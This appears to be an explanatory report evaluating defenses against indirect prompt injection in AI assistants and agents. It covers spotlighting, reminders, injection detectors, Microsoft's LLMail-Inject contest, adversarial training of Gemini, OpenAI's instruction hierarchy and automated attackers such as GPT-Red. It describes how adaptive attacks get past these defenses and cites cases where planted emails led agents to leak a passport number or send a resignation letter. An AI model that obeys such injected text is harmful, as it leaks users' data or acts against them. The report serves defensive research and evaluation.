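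In a few cases the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one, most clearly against paraphrasing, where a second model rewrites the outside text before Gemini reads it. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model sometimes provides poor feedback for the attacker's search, which then misses texts that would have worked. Because an attacker can still use the texts from the static attack, the higher of the two success rates is the better measure of a defense. By that measure paraphrasing also failed, with an attack success rate of 95.2 percent.

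These figures don't show how often attackers would have stolen Gemini users' passport numbers. Because testing every defense took a lot of resources, Shi and colleagues used one calendar scenario, and they tested the model without the filters and other safeguards in Google's products. They also assumed that the assistant would always retrieve the planted text and that nobody would limit or notice the attacker's queries. On the other hand, the searches for attacks were all automated, and a person might have found one that they missed.

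Results also varied by model. In an earlier static email test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the ASR from between 82 and 98 percent to 3 percent or less. But against Actor Critic, the model gave an empty response 67.8 percent of the time. An empty response protects the passport number but lets an attacker deprive the user of her summary. On the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro, Actor Critic still succeeded 33.4 percent of the time. Summaries of harmless emails were about as good as before on both models. Spotlighting roughly doubled the number of tokens in the outside text, typically adding 100 to 200.

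Shi and colleagues concluded from these earlier experiments that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's text, making it harder to recognize as a command. They therefore expected it to work less well in languages such as Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word. If they are right, the model had not learned to treat marked text as untrusted. That would help explain why the protection shrank so much once attackers could search for wording that worked despite the marking.

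### Reminders around the outside text

The Warning defense did far better than spotlighting. It adds a message after the outside text, just before the model responds, telling the model not to expose the user's private information. The best adaptive attacker, TAP, succeeded 10.8 percent of the time against it, compared with 100 percent when Gemini had no defense.

The message's position is probably part of the reason. Shi and colleagues had tested the effect of position on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using a description of injection attacks. Putting the description in the system prompt left the attack success rate almost unchanged at 98.2 percent. Putting it after the retrieved email lowered the rate to 63.4 percent, and adding one sample attack with the correct response lowered it to 19.8 percent. However, the later position also reduced the quality score for summaries of harmless emails from 0.29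 to as low as 0.12.

The wording also suited the test unusually well, because the warning prohibited exposing private information, which was what the attacker was trying to make the model do. A message about private data might do little against an injection that deletes a meeting or changes a payment amount. Shi and colleagues caution that the defense probably overfits to their simple setting, in which the attacker needs only one extra tool call, and may do worse against attacks that chain several calls.

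The reminder could also block legitimate requests, such as a user asking her assistant to send her passport number to a travel agent. A narrower rule would have to specify whom each user trusts, which a fixed reminder can't do. The 10.8 percent result is therefore good evidence that a late, specific reminder can stop a specific harm, but weak evidence that reminders protect an assistant with many tools. Shi and colleagues also tried the warning on a model trained to resist injections, where TAP's rate was 6.2 percent.

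Google uses reminders in its products and calls the technique "security thought reinforcement". It is one of the layers of defense Google announced for Gemini in June 2025. Google says the technique places security instructions around the content to remind the model to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions. Classifiers first filter out content they recognize as malicious, so the reminders are meant for what the classifiers miss. A diagram in the announcement also shows a reasoning step that can block the final response. Google gave no success rates for this layer, and the results for the Warning defense are not a substitute because the wording and surrounding safeguards may differ.

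### Spotlighting in Microsoft's products

At its 2025 Build conference, Microsoft presented spotlighting as a feature of its injection detector, Prompt Shields. Developers who build applications with Microsoft's AI services can now turn spotlighting on, and the software then encodes documents for them.

Microsoft's current documentation still lists the feature as a preview that is off by default. It uses base64 encoding, the version that Hines and colleagues recommended for the most capable models, and works only with models that developers reach through the Chat Completions API. Microsoft doesn't charge for it directly, but encoded documents use more tokens, which can raise the bill or push a long document past the model's input limit. The model also sometimes tells the user, without being asked, that the document was encoded in base64.

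Microsoft was less careful in its announcement of the public preview. It repeated the fall from over 50 percent to below 2 percent, which came from the 2024 keyword test on much older models. It also advertised spotlighting as a way to detect and block suspicious instructions, whereas the documentation says it changes the text so that the model treats it as less trustworthy. A developer who reads only the announcement could easily expect more protection than spotlighting provides.

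Microsoft also uses spotlighting internally and describes the delimiting version as using a randomized marker. The test results support its policy of not relying on such a method alone.

### Retests in 2026

Several retests in 2026 used delimiting, the version that Hines and colleagues had advised against, partly because it is built into AgentDojo, a popular benchmark in which an AI agent does simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks. These tests therefore provide little evidence about the encoding that Microsoft offers its customers.

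Delimiting did poorly against static attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from AgentDojo's published runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack success rate was 40.2 percent with delimiting and 25.4 percent when the software repeated the user's request after the outside text. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that delimiting helped only one of four models, Llama 3.3. It made no difference to DeepSeek-V3 and raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini by 3.3 percentage points.

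Such tests are less informative on newer models. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all of AgentDojo's standard banking attacks without any defense. With spotlighting on, two of 20 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash. Twenty attempts are too few to show that spotlighting made the model less safe, but the results show that a low success rate for static attacks on a new model may have nothing to do with the marking.

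In the most informative retest, *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built attacks into three existing benchmarks: AppWorld, where an agent uses consumer apps; VitaBench, where it handles customer service; and Terminal-Bench, where it works on a command line. A language model revised each attack for up to 12 rounds against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They tested delimiting with a random marker and "sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the agent's score on ordinary tasks, both in percent.

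| Defense | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 / 82.5 | 45.9 / 96.0 | 44.4 / 82.2 |
| Spotlighting | 25.0 / 80.4 | 20.0 / 92.6 | 37.8 / 77.8 |
| Sandwiching | 20.8 / 73.6 | 24.7 / 88.8 | 22.2 / 68.9 |

Spotlighting cut the attack success rate by half or more on two benchmarks but only slightly on the command line. It also lowered the agent's score on ordinary tasks by 2 to 4 points and used 9 to 14 percent more tokens. Sandwiching, which repeats the request, protected more consistently but lowered the agent's score by 7 to 13 points. But in the GPT-4o runs, it had raised the share of ordinary tasks completed from 67.1 to 82.9 percent, so the effect on usefulness seems to depend on the model and the tasks.

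Halving the attack success rate is a good result for such a small change, and a developer with no better option should probably use it. But the benefit depends on how hard the attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had far more computing power, got past both spotlighting and sandwiching more than 95 percent of the time. A defense that works only against attackers with little computing power is poor protection for a mailbox or a bank account.

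*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With spotlighting, the rate was 54.5 percent for static attacks and 36.2 percent for adaptive ones. With a reminder, the rates were 45.0 and 29.6 percent. The adaptive rates were lower partly because the system had to produce a new text even when one of its starting texts already worked well. A real attacker would have kept the working text, so these results make marking look more effective than it is.

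Their study also found that marking is badly suited to requests that leave the choice of action to the outside text, such as asking an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Without a defense, 83.3 percent of static attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in such tasks, compared with 54.6 and 36.2 percent in two groups of more precise requests. Spotlighting left this pattern essentially unchanged. The system prompt tells the model to obey nothing in the marked text, but the user has asked it to do what the text says, so the model has to work out which instructions the user would want it to follow.

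Reminders work less well with long documents. *MINE* (2026) describes a test on Llama 3.1 70B, using an attack designed to beat a different defense. Lengthening the documents raised the attack's success rate from 16.3 to 39.8 percent against sandwiching, and from 61.1 to more than 97 percent against a plain reminder.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why labels fail. The paper measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that this depends on how the text sounds, even when a label identifies a different source. Models therefore represent a web page command that sounds like the user much like a command from the user. The degree of this confusion, measured before the model generated any output, predicted whether an attack would succeed. Marking text as untrusted gives the model another clue about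 its source, but the attacker still controls how the text sounds.

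## Detecting injected instructions

A detector is separate software that flags signs of an injection, so that the defense doesn't depend only on the model resisting the attacker's text. Most detectors check outside text before the model reads it, while others check the model's internal state or its proposed action. Text detectors stop many attacks, but they work best on attacks that resemble their training data. In Google's tests, checking the proposed action worked far better, though Google did not measure how often that check would interrupt legitimate work.

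### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

The usual text detector is a classifier, a model that has learned from examples to sort inputs into categories. When an assistant fetches an email, the application passes the text to the classifier, which returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the application can drop the email, stop the task, ask a person or just log the event. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

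Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms when nearly all the text is harmless. Suppose a service reads a million emails a day, of which 100 contain injections, and its detector catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless emails. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If the detector's errors are independent, a user who asks for a summary of twenty harmless emails has an 18 percent chance of having at least one flagged. To keep false alarms from outnumbering real ones, the detector could flag only about one harmless email in 11,000.

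Detectors that look adequate at their default settings can do badly when developers demand few false alarms. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents an academic detector, unrelated to Microsoft's similarly named product, and also tests Meta's PromptGuard. At its default threshold of 0.5, PromptGuard caught 22.8 percent of injections and flagged 2.9 percent of harmless inputs. With the threshold raised so that it flagged about 1 percent of harmless inputs, it caught only 12.8 percent of injections.

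False alarms add up when an agent calls several tools to finish one task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present. One popular open detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1 percent of the harmless results, enough to stop 69.1 percent of the tasks. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a one-line message confirming a password change.

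### Prompt Shields and Google's classifiers

Prompt Shields is a language model that Microsoft fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. Microsoft says it trained the model on known injection techniques in multiple languages and continually updates it for new techniques. The version that checks documents looks for commands to steal or delete data, commit fraud, spread malware, falsify information or make the assistant unusable. It also looks for familiar methods of manipulation, such as role-play and encoded text.

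Developers can have Prompt Shields scan documents that arrive with the user's input, results returned by tools, or both. The documented response is only true or false, so a developer who gets too many false alarms has no threshold to adjust. Microsoft suggests switching from "block" to "annotate", which records the alarm but lets the text through, or exempting trusted sources from scanning. Exemptions are risky because a trusted source can contain a stranger's words, such as a customer's email pasted into a shared company document. A company's security staff can also receive the alarms through Microsoft Defender, which helps them connect several attempts by one attacker even if the application blocks nothing.

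Google built content classifiers from its catalog of reported attacks. They screen emails and files when a user asks Gemini about Workspace data. If every item contains malicious instructions, Gemini blocks the response. If only some do, it leaves those out and answers from the rest. When a defense takes effect, Google shows the user a notice with a link to an explanation. A false alarm does less harm when it removes one email than when it blocks the whole answer, although that email may be the one the user needed. Google's announcement doesn't include detection or false-alarm rates.

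Both companies train their classifiers on known attacks, so the classifiers could amount to payload patching on a large scale. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* says the company regularly adds defenses as new attack types are uncovered. This is a sensible way to maintain a detector, but it is also a patch cycle. A classifier defends against the whole class only to the extent that it catches attacks that were not in its training data, and EchoLeak had already shown that an attacker could write one that Microsoft's classifier missed.

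### Microsoft's public contest

Microsoft tested Prompt Shields against hundreds of human attackers in a public contest that it ran with academic partners. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which used an imaginary email assistant that could send mail. Participants wrote an email that the assistant would read while answering a fixed request, such as one to summarize recent messages. To win, they had to get the email past the defense and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest of four levels, that message had to include a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

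The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. A second phase that spring, with stronger defenses, brought the total to 839 participants and 461,640 submissions. Participants knew which defense they faced and roughly how it worked, but they did not see the system prompt, the exact spotlighting markers or the assistant's reply. After each attempt, they learned whether the detector had caught it and whether the assistant had called the tool, and they faced no penalty for failing. These conditions made the contest a strong adaptive test, though real attackers rarely get such detailed feedback.

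Besides Prompt Shields and spotlighting, the organizers tested an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to flag injections) and TaskTracker (a research detector from Microsoft). They also tested all four defenses together.

TaskTracker looks for a change in what the model is trying to do. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. TaskTracker records the activations after the model has read the user's request (h₁) and again after it has read the outside text (h₂). It then computes

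score = w · (h₂ − h₁) + b

where w and b are weights learned from clean and injected examples. A harmless email should leave the model's representation of its task much as it was, while an injection should shift it in a recognizable direction. The method needs access to activations, which companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide. In the contest, TaskTracker read the activations of Microsoft's open Phi models even when the assistant itself ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so a developer can run it on a second model.

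The table gives the main results, all in percent except attempts. Team success is the share of teams that solved the hardest level on GPT-4o-mini, among those that tried it. Attempts are how many tries a successful team made, on average, before its first success, across all levels of the first phase. Detection covers submissions that made the assistant call the mail tool, whether or not the detector they faced caught them. False alarms are based on 1,000 real business emails from the energy company Enron.

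| Defense | Team success | Attempts | Detected, phase 1 | Detected, phase 2 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, original version | 60.0 | 89 | 60.4 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9 | – | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 44.0 | 159 | 76.1 | 89.6 | 4.0 |
| LLM judge | 31.8 | 506 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 5.0 |
| All together | 16.6 | – | 99.8 | – | 10.0 |

By most of these measures, Prompt Shields was the weakest detector, but it was also the only one that raised no false alarms on the Enron emails. In a service that reads a million emails a day, a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Zero false alarms in 1,000 emails is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 a day, which is still a burden. The detection and false-alarm rates are not exactly comparable, because the detection rates for Prompt Shields and TaskTracker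 come from a strict threshold of 0.99 and the false-alarm rates come from the contest's own settings. Still, Microsoft's choice of a detector that raises few false alarms but misses many attacks is defensible for a product that scans everything, provided that customers don't mistake it for a complete defense.

Microsoft's updated classifier caught 67.8 percent of first-phase attacks, about 7 points more than the original. But it caught only 48.7 percent of second-phase attacks, a lower rate than the original had achieved in the first phase. The organizers had deliberately made the second set unfamiliar by using a blocklist to reject first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them. A classifier that recognized the whole class of attacks should have handled that change better.

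TaskTracker did much better. Its detection rate rose in the second phase, and a version applied to the newer Phi-4 model, trained on the same data as before, caught 99.8 percent of second-phase attacks. This is good evidence that it detects something more general than wording, although every attack in the contest had much the same goal of sending an email. It also flagged 5.7 percent of the Enron emails, which is too many for a busy mail service.

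Abdelnabi and colleagues think that text classifiers struggle because ordinary work email is full of instructions. "Please send the report" could be a coworker's request to the user or an attacker's request to the assistant. They recommend detectors that consider whom an instruction addresses and whether the resulting action fits what the user asked for.

Even imperfect detectors made attacks harder. Fewer than 1 percent of first-phase submissions succeeded from start to finish. Submissions that the detectors flagged triggered the mail tool about 19 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for those they did not flag. This suggests that disguising an attack tends to weaken it, though some of the gap probably comes from participants who sent harmless text to test the detectors.

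In the second phase, no submission beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini. The organizers had changed several defenses at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The combination also flagged 10 percent of the Enron emails at the first-phase settings, a rate the organizers acknowledge would be too high for a deployed product without further adjustment.

### How far training on known attacks carries over

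Independent tests of Prompt Shields are scarce. Alice, a company that sells a competing detector, reported in a 2025 benchmark that Microsoft's service caught 27.3 percent of attacks and flagged 2.8 percent of harmless prompts. Alice's own product did best, catching 82.6 percent of attacks and flagging 5.4 percent of harmless prompts. The test mixed different kinds of prompts, so its figures are weak evidence about instructions hidden in documents. In *Azure Prompt Shields Guardrail*, Mozilla.ai warns developers that hosted detectors have known gaps under adaptive attack and advises using Prompt Shields as one layer among several.

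Liu tested fifteen detectors with downloadable models but could not include commercial services. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted published attacks and labeled any tool result that changed as injected. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied attacks inside emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

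The first column of the table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that a detector would stop at its default threshold when no attack is present. The other columns give the percentage of injections it catches when the threshold allows 1 percent false alarms.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prismor | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
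| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard's training data explains its lopsided results. The data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs, but none of the attacks Liu used for the BIPIA column. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard detected 52.1 percent of the tool results containing those 53 attacks and 55.8 percent of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's wording made no apparent difference when the surrounding text was unlike the training data.

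Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks because it had trained on similar-looking material: structured tool results with instructions planted in them. Liu found no overlap, however, between the benchmarks' attacks and the agent-related datasets used to train Horizon-Labs.

The better detectors can catch wording they have never seen, so "payload patching at scale" is too harsh a description of them, but they generalize much less well to new settings. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 long agent tasks and 56 attack scenarios, likewise found that classifiers designed for chat safety did poorly on injections planted in an agent's environment. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Existing detectors did poorly, but detectors trained specifically for indirect injection generalized well to other types of attack. Reducing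 the share of injected examples in training lowered the rate of false alarms but raised the rate of missed attacks by more.

This limitation probably matters less to Google, which can train on the kinds of emails and documents Gemini reads in Workspace, than to a developer who buys a general detector for an unusual application. Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. Nearly every detector in Liu's study missed most BIPIA injections that asked for an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, caught 93 percent of these, while the next best detector caught 39 percent. All of these attacks were static, so the detection rates are upper bounds.

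### Four detectors on Gemini 2.0

Shi and colleagues tested four detectors in the same calendar scenario they had used for spotlighting, where the attacker wants the user's passport number. They counted an attack as successful only if Gemini leaked the number and the detector did not flag the attack.

The perplexity filter measures how improbable the outside text is according to a language model and flags it if it is too improbable. In self-reflection, Gemini judges whether the text and its own response show an injection. The retrieved data classifier uses a separate model to judge whether Gemini's response follows instructions in the outside text. The user instruction classifier also uses a separate model, but gives it only the user's request and Gemini's response, not the attacker's email or invitation.

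The table gives each attacker's highest attack success rate in percent.

| Detector | Actor Critic, static | Actor Critic, adaptive | Beam Search, static | Beam Search, adaptive | TAP, static | TAP, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 65.4 | 75.0 | 97.8 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 62.4 |
| Self-reflection | 44.2 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 66.2 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Retrieved data classifier | 68.2 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 14.8 | 37.6 | 10.8 |
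| User instruction classifier | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

The perplexity filter was nearly useless. Shi and colleagues set its threshold to allow 1 percent false alarms, and the best attack still succeeded 99.8 percent of the time. The filter can catch strings of random-looking tokens, but Actor Critic and TAP produce fluent sentences. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 75 percent of Beam Search attacks and none from Actor Critic or TAP. On Gemini 2.0, Beam Search attacks usually got through too.

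On Gemini 1.5, self-reflection caught at least 91 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with a false alarm rate of zero on Flash and 2 percent on the more capable Pro. But those tests used static attacks, and on Gemini 2.0 an adaptive attacker succeeded 66.2 percent of the time. Detection also depends on how the prompt describes prompt injection, ranging from 22.8 to 81.6 percent across three descriptions. Google still includes a self-reflection check in Workspace Studio, alongside a series of specialized classifiers. The combination may work better than either method alone, but Google's description of the product doesn't establish that.

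The retrieved data classifier's low success rates for adaptive attacks are misleading, since Actor Critic's static text succeeded against it 68.2 percent of the time. The classifier also reads the attacker's text, so an injection could target both it and Gemini. Its false-alarm rates on Gemini 1.5 were prohibitive, at 82.1 percent with Flash and 31.1 percent with Pro. Shi and colleagues measured these rates on 10,000 summaries of spam emails that contained no injections. Google had tuned the classifier to find unsafe content, so it probably flagged the spam itself. A detector trained to find injections might do much better.

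The user instruction classifier did far better than the others, with attacks succeeding at most 3.0 percent of the time. If a user asks Gemini to summarize a meeting invitation and it tries to write her passport number into the event, the action is suspicious whatever the invitation said. The classifier doesn't need to recognize the attack, so new wording is much less likely to defeat it. In this respect, it is closer to a defense against the whole class than any detector that depends on examples of hostile text.

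The calendar test suited this approach, though, because a request for a summary gives the assistant no reason to change anything. Shi and colleagues describe a harder case in which a user asks the assistant to read her emails and forward the work-related ones to her work account. If an injection changed the forwarding address, the resulting action would look much like the one she requested. An attacker could also try to place instructions for the classifier inside Gemini's proposed action, but would have to mislead Gemini first and then the classifier.

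Shi and colleagues did not run this detector in their Gemini 1.5 experiments, and they left measuring its false-alarm rate to later work. They warn that it may block legitimate actions that seem unrelated to the request. If a user asks an assistant to prepare for a trip, for instance, it could reasonably check her calendar, email a colleague and move a meeting. The 3.0 percent result shows that the check is hard to evade, but judging whether people could comfortably use it would require a false-alarm rate for tasks like this one.

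Google has since added a similar defense to Chrome. According to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025), the User Alignment Critic uses a second model to evaluate the browser agent's actions in isolation from malicious prompts. The agent shops, fills in forms and moves between sites, so the critic has to evaluate a much wider range of legitimate actions than the classifier in the calendar test.

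## Training models to ignore injected instructions

Marking and detection do not change the model, so an attack that gets past them can mislead it as easily as before. Adversarial training modifies the model by training it on attacks paired with the correct responses. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do this, and the measured gains are large, including on tools left out of the training. Attacks become less likely to succeed, but some still can. The lowest failure rates come from tests that used either old attacks or attacks from the same automated attacker that supplied the training examples.

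### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini, continuing its training on examples of one particular behavior. They first created many realistic conversations in which an assistant uses tools to fetch email, summarize documents or check a calendar. The conversations varied in their tools, their earlier exchanges and the private data an attacker might want. This variety matters because a model trained in only one setting may learn to be careful only there.

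Shi and colleagues then generated a first batch of attacks with TAP, Actor Critic and Beam Search, the automated attackers from their tests of other defenses. A fourth program used these as seeds to generate many thousands more. They planted the successful attacks in the conversations.

Finally, each conversation needed a correct response for the model to imitate, such as a summary of the email with no attempt to send anything out. Shi and colleagues got these responses from Gemini itself by adding the Warning, the reminder about private data that had worked well on Gemini 2.0. They used the user instruction classifier, which compares a response with the user's request alone, to discard any response that still obeyed the attacker. Because the remaining responses were in Gemini's own style, training on them was less likely to disturb its other abilities.

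In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses that ignore injected instructions. Google combined this with reinforcement learning, which needs no example responses because the model writes its own and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

To check that Gemini had learned more than a list of dangerous functions, Shi and colleagues attacked different tools in training and in testing. The training set included the function that sends email but not the one that creates calendar events. They also used different conversations and private data in training and in testing.

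### New attacks and old attacks on Gemini 2.5

Shi and colleagues then ran adaptive attacks on Gemini 2.5 with no other defense in place. The attacker wanted the user's passport number sent by email or written into a calendar event. The table gives the attack success rate in percent and, in parentheses, the number of queries the attacker made to develop its text.

| Task | Model | TAP | Actor Critic | Beam Search |
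|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (tool used in training) | Gemini 2.0 | 99.8 (2,700) | 66.2 (540) | 74.8 (12,519) |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 53.6 (2,160) | 40.8 (1,560) | 4.2 (12,519) |
| Calendar (tool not used in training) | Gemini 2.0 | 100 (4,320) | 96.8 (16,740) | 98.6 (125,188) |
| | Gemini 2.5 | 94.6 (2,160) | 59.6 (12,480) | 0 (no success) |

The mean fell from 89.4 percent to 42.1 percent. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of approximately 47 percent, but it is a drop of 47 percentage points, or about 53 percent in relative terms. The mean fell by 47 points on each of the two tasks, which is good evidence that the training carried over to a tool Gemini had not practiced with.

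The effect varied widely around that mean, however. After training, Beam Search almost stopped working. The success rate of TAP, the best attacker, fell 46 points on the email task, which used a familiar tool, but only 5 points on the calendar task, which used an unfamiliar one. TAP still succeeded 94.6 percent of the time on the calendar task, and it needed half as many queries to find its attack text as it had against Gemini 2.0.

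The comparison also involves two different models. Gemini 2.5 is considerably more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this probably limited the improvement against fluent attacks such as TAP's. If so, the training helped more than the table shows. Finding out would require testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without the training.

Before developing new attacks, Shi and colleagues ran a static test of 1,799 prompts containing attacks that had worked against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that they would have judged Gemini 2.5 more robust than it is if they had stopped there.

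Adding the Warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6 to 6.2 percent. The Warning alone had held TAP to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, so it probably accounts for most of the drop. This is a little surprising, because the safe responses used in training came from a Gemini that had the Warning in its prompt, so Google was in effect teaching the model to behave as if the Warning were always present. That training mostly failed to carry over to an unfamiliar tool and the best attacker.

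The training does not seem to have made Gemini less useful. Academic studies had often found that adversarial training makes models worse at ordinary tasks, but the trained Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard for chat answers, level with other top models at its launch. LMArena does not test how well an assistant handles a mailbox, but a serious loss of ability would probably have lowered the score.

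### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI also trains its models to follow the instruction hierarchy, a general rule that prioritizes instructions by their source. The model provider's system message comes first, followed by messages from the application's developer and then from the user. Tool messages, which contain the web pages, emails and other material that tools return, come last.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper from March, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the top. Then, for each source in turn,

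Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the model ignores the user's. If the user asks for a poem, the model can satisfy both by writing one that doesn't contain the PIN.

The rule doesn't stop an injection if the model applies it literally. The two instructions in the hotel-booking example don't conflict, because the assistant could summarize the mail and also send off the booking. The rule protects the user only if the model interprets her request as excluding actions she didn't ask for. Guo and colleagues presumably intend this stricter reading, since they call tool messages untrusted. But the model then has to judge what a request covers, which is harder than comparing ranks.

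IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks for reinforcement learning. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as to write valid JSON (a data format) or never to reveal a password, and a blank space for a lower-ranking message. A short program checks whether the response obeyed the high-ranking instruction. Guo and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a model in training can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. They also kept the tasks easy, so that a failure would reflect a mistake about which instruction ranks higher rather than a lack of skill.

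During training, an attacking model writes an injected message, receives a response from the current version of the defending model, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder to resist as the defending model improves, even though the attacking model does not change.

A model could score well on many of these tasks by refusing everything that mentions a password. To prevent this, one group of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

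They trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on the full set of tasks. Its average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Its score rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal test of injections against agents, and from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark. The gain on the internal test is striking because the training tasks were simple text exercises, very different from an agent sending email. But that test was static, and the small gain on the public benchmark is also a reason for caution.

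Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts. Successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510 for each combination of model and task type. They succeeded on 36.2 percent of their assigned tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against it (52 versus 33). When a second model checked the responses, the rate fell to 7.1 percent. These are good results from an adaptive test, but the tasks were of the same types as in training, so they don't show how the model would handle malicious emails. When Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate started low and climbed steadily.

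The training barely changed the model's scores on science and mathematics tests, but it lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with o1, an older OpenAI model, from 71 to 66 percent. It also lowered a score for users' preferences from 46 to 40 percent. Guo and colleagues call these losses slight, but they are large enough to matter to a company whose best-known product is a chatbot.

Extra defenses also became less useful after training. Repeating the high-ranking instruction after the attack made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with little downside. On the trained model, extra defenses helped little and had larger downsides, and some reduced both robustness and ability. Google, by contrast, benefited from adding the Warning. The results probably differ because the trained GPT-5-Mini already resisted most of the fixed attacks used to compare these defenses. The second model that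 checked responses did help against adaptive attacks, whether from people or a trained model.

### OpenAI's automated attackers

IH-Challenge used a fixed attacking model. OpenAI trained the attacker as well as the agent for its AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's actions and private reasoning. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection. OpenAI trains the next version of the agent on the attacks that succeed, prioritizing those the current version fails to resist.

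In one case, OpenAI's own attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for help with an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI used this attack to harden Atlas, and it used records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt. OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who cannot. When OpenAI announced its December 2025 update to Atlas, it did not report how often attacks succeeded before or after the update.

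The approach grew into GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find injections and announced in July 2026. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the model's training as self-play, in which GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models learn at the same time. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. As the defenders improve, familiar attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. It can change only a single tool result or a few ordinary files, as a real attacker might, and automatic checks reject attacks that break such limits. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as in some of its largest post-training runs, and it doesn't release the model to the public.

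OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), compares the GPT-Red model with human testers. Both attacked GPT-5.1 in a copy of an earlier public injection contest, whose scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for the humans. Some of this advantage probably comes from its tools. In the same setting, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack and did better when it could query the target first. But GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both could make the same number of queries, so its special training helped too.

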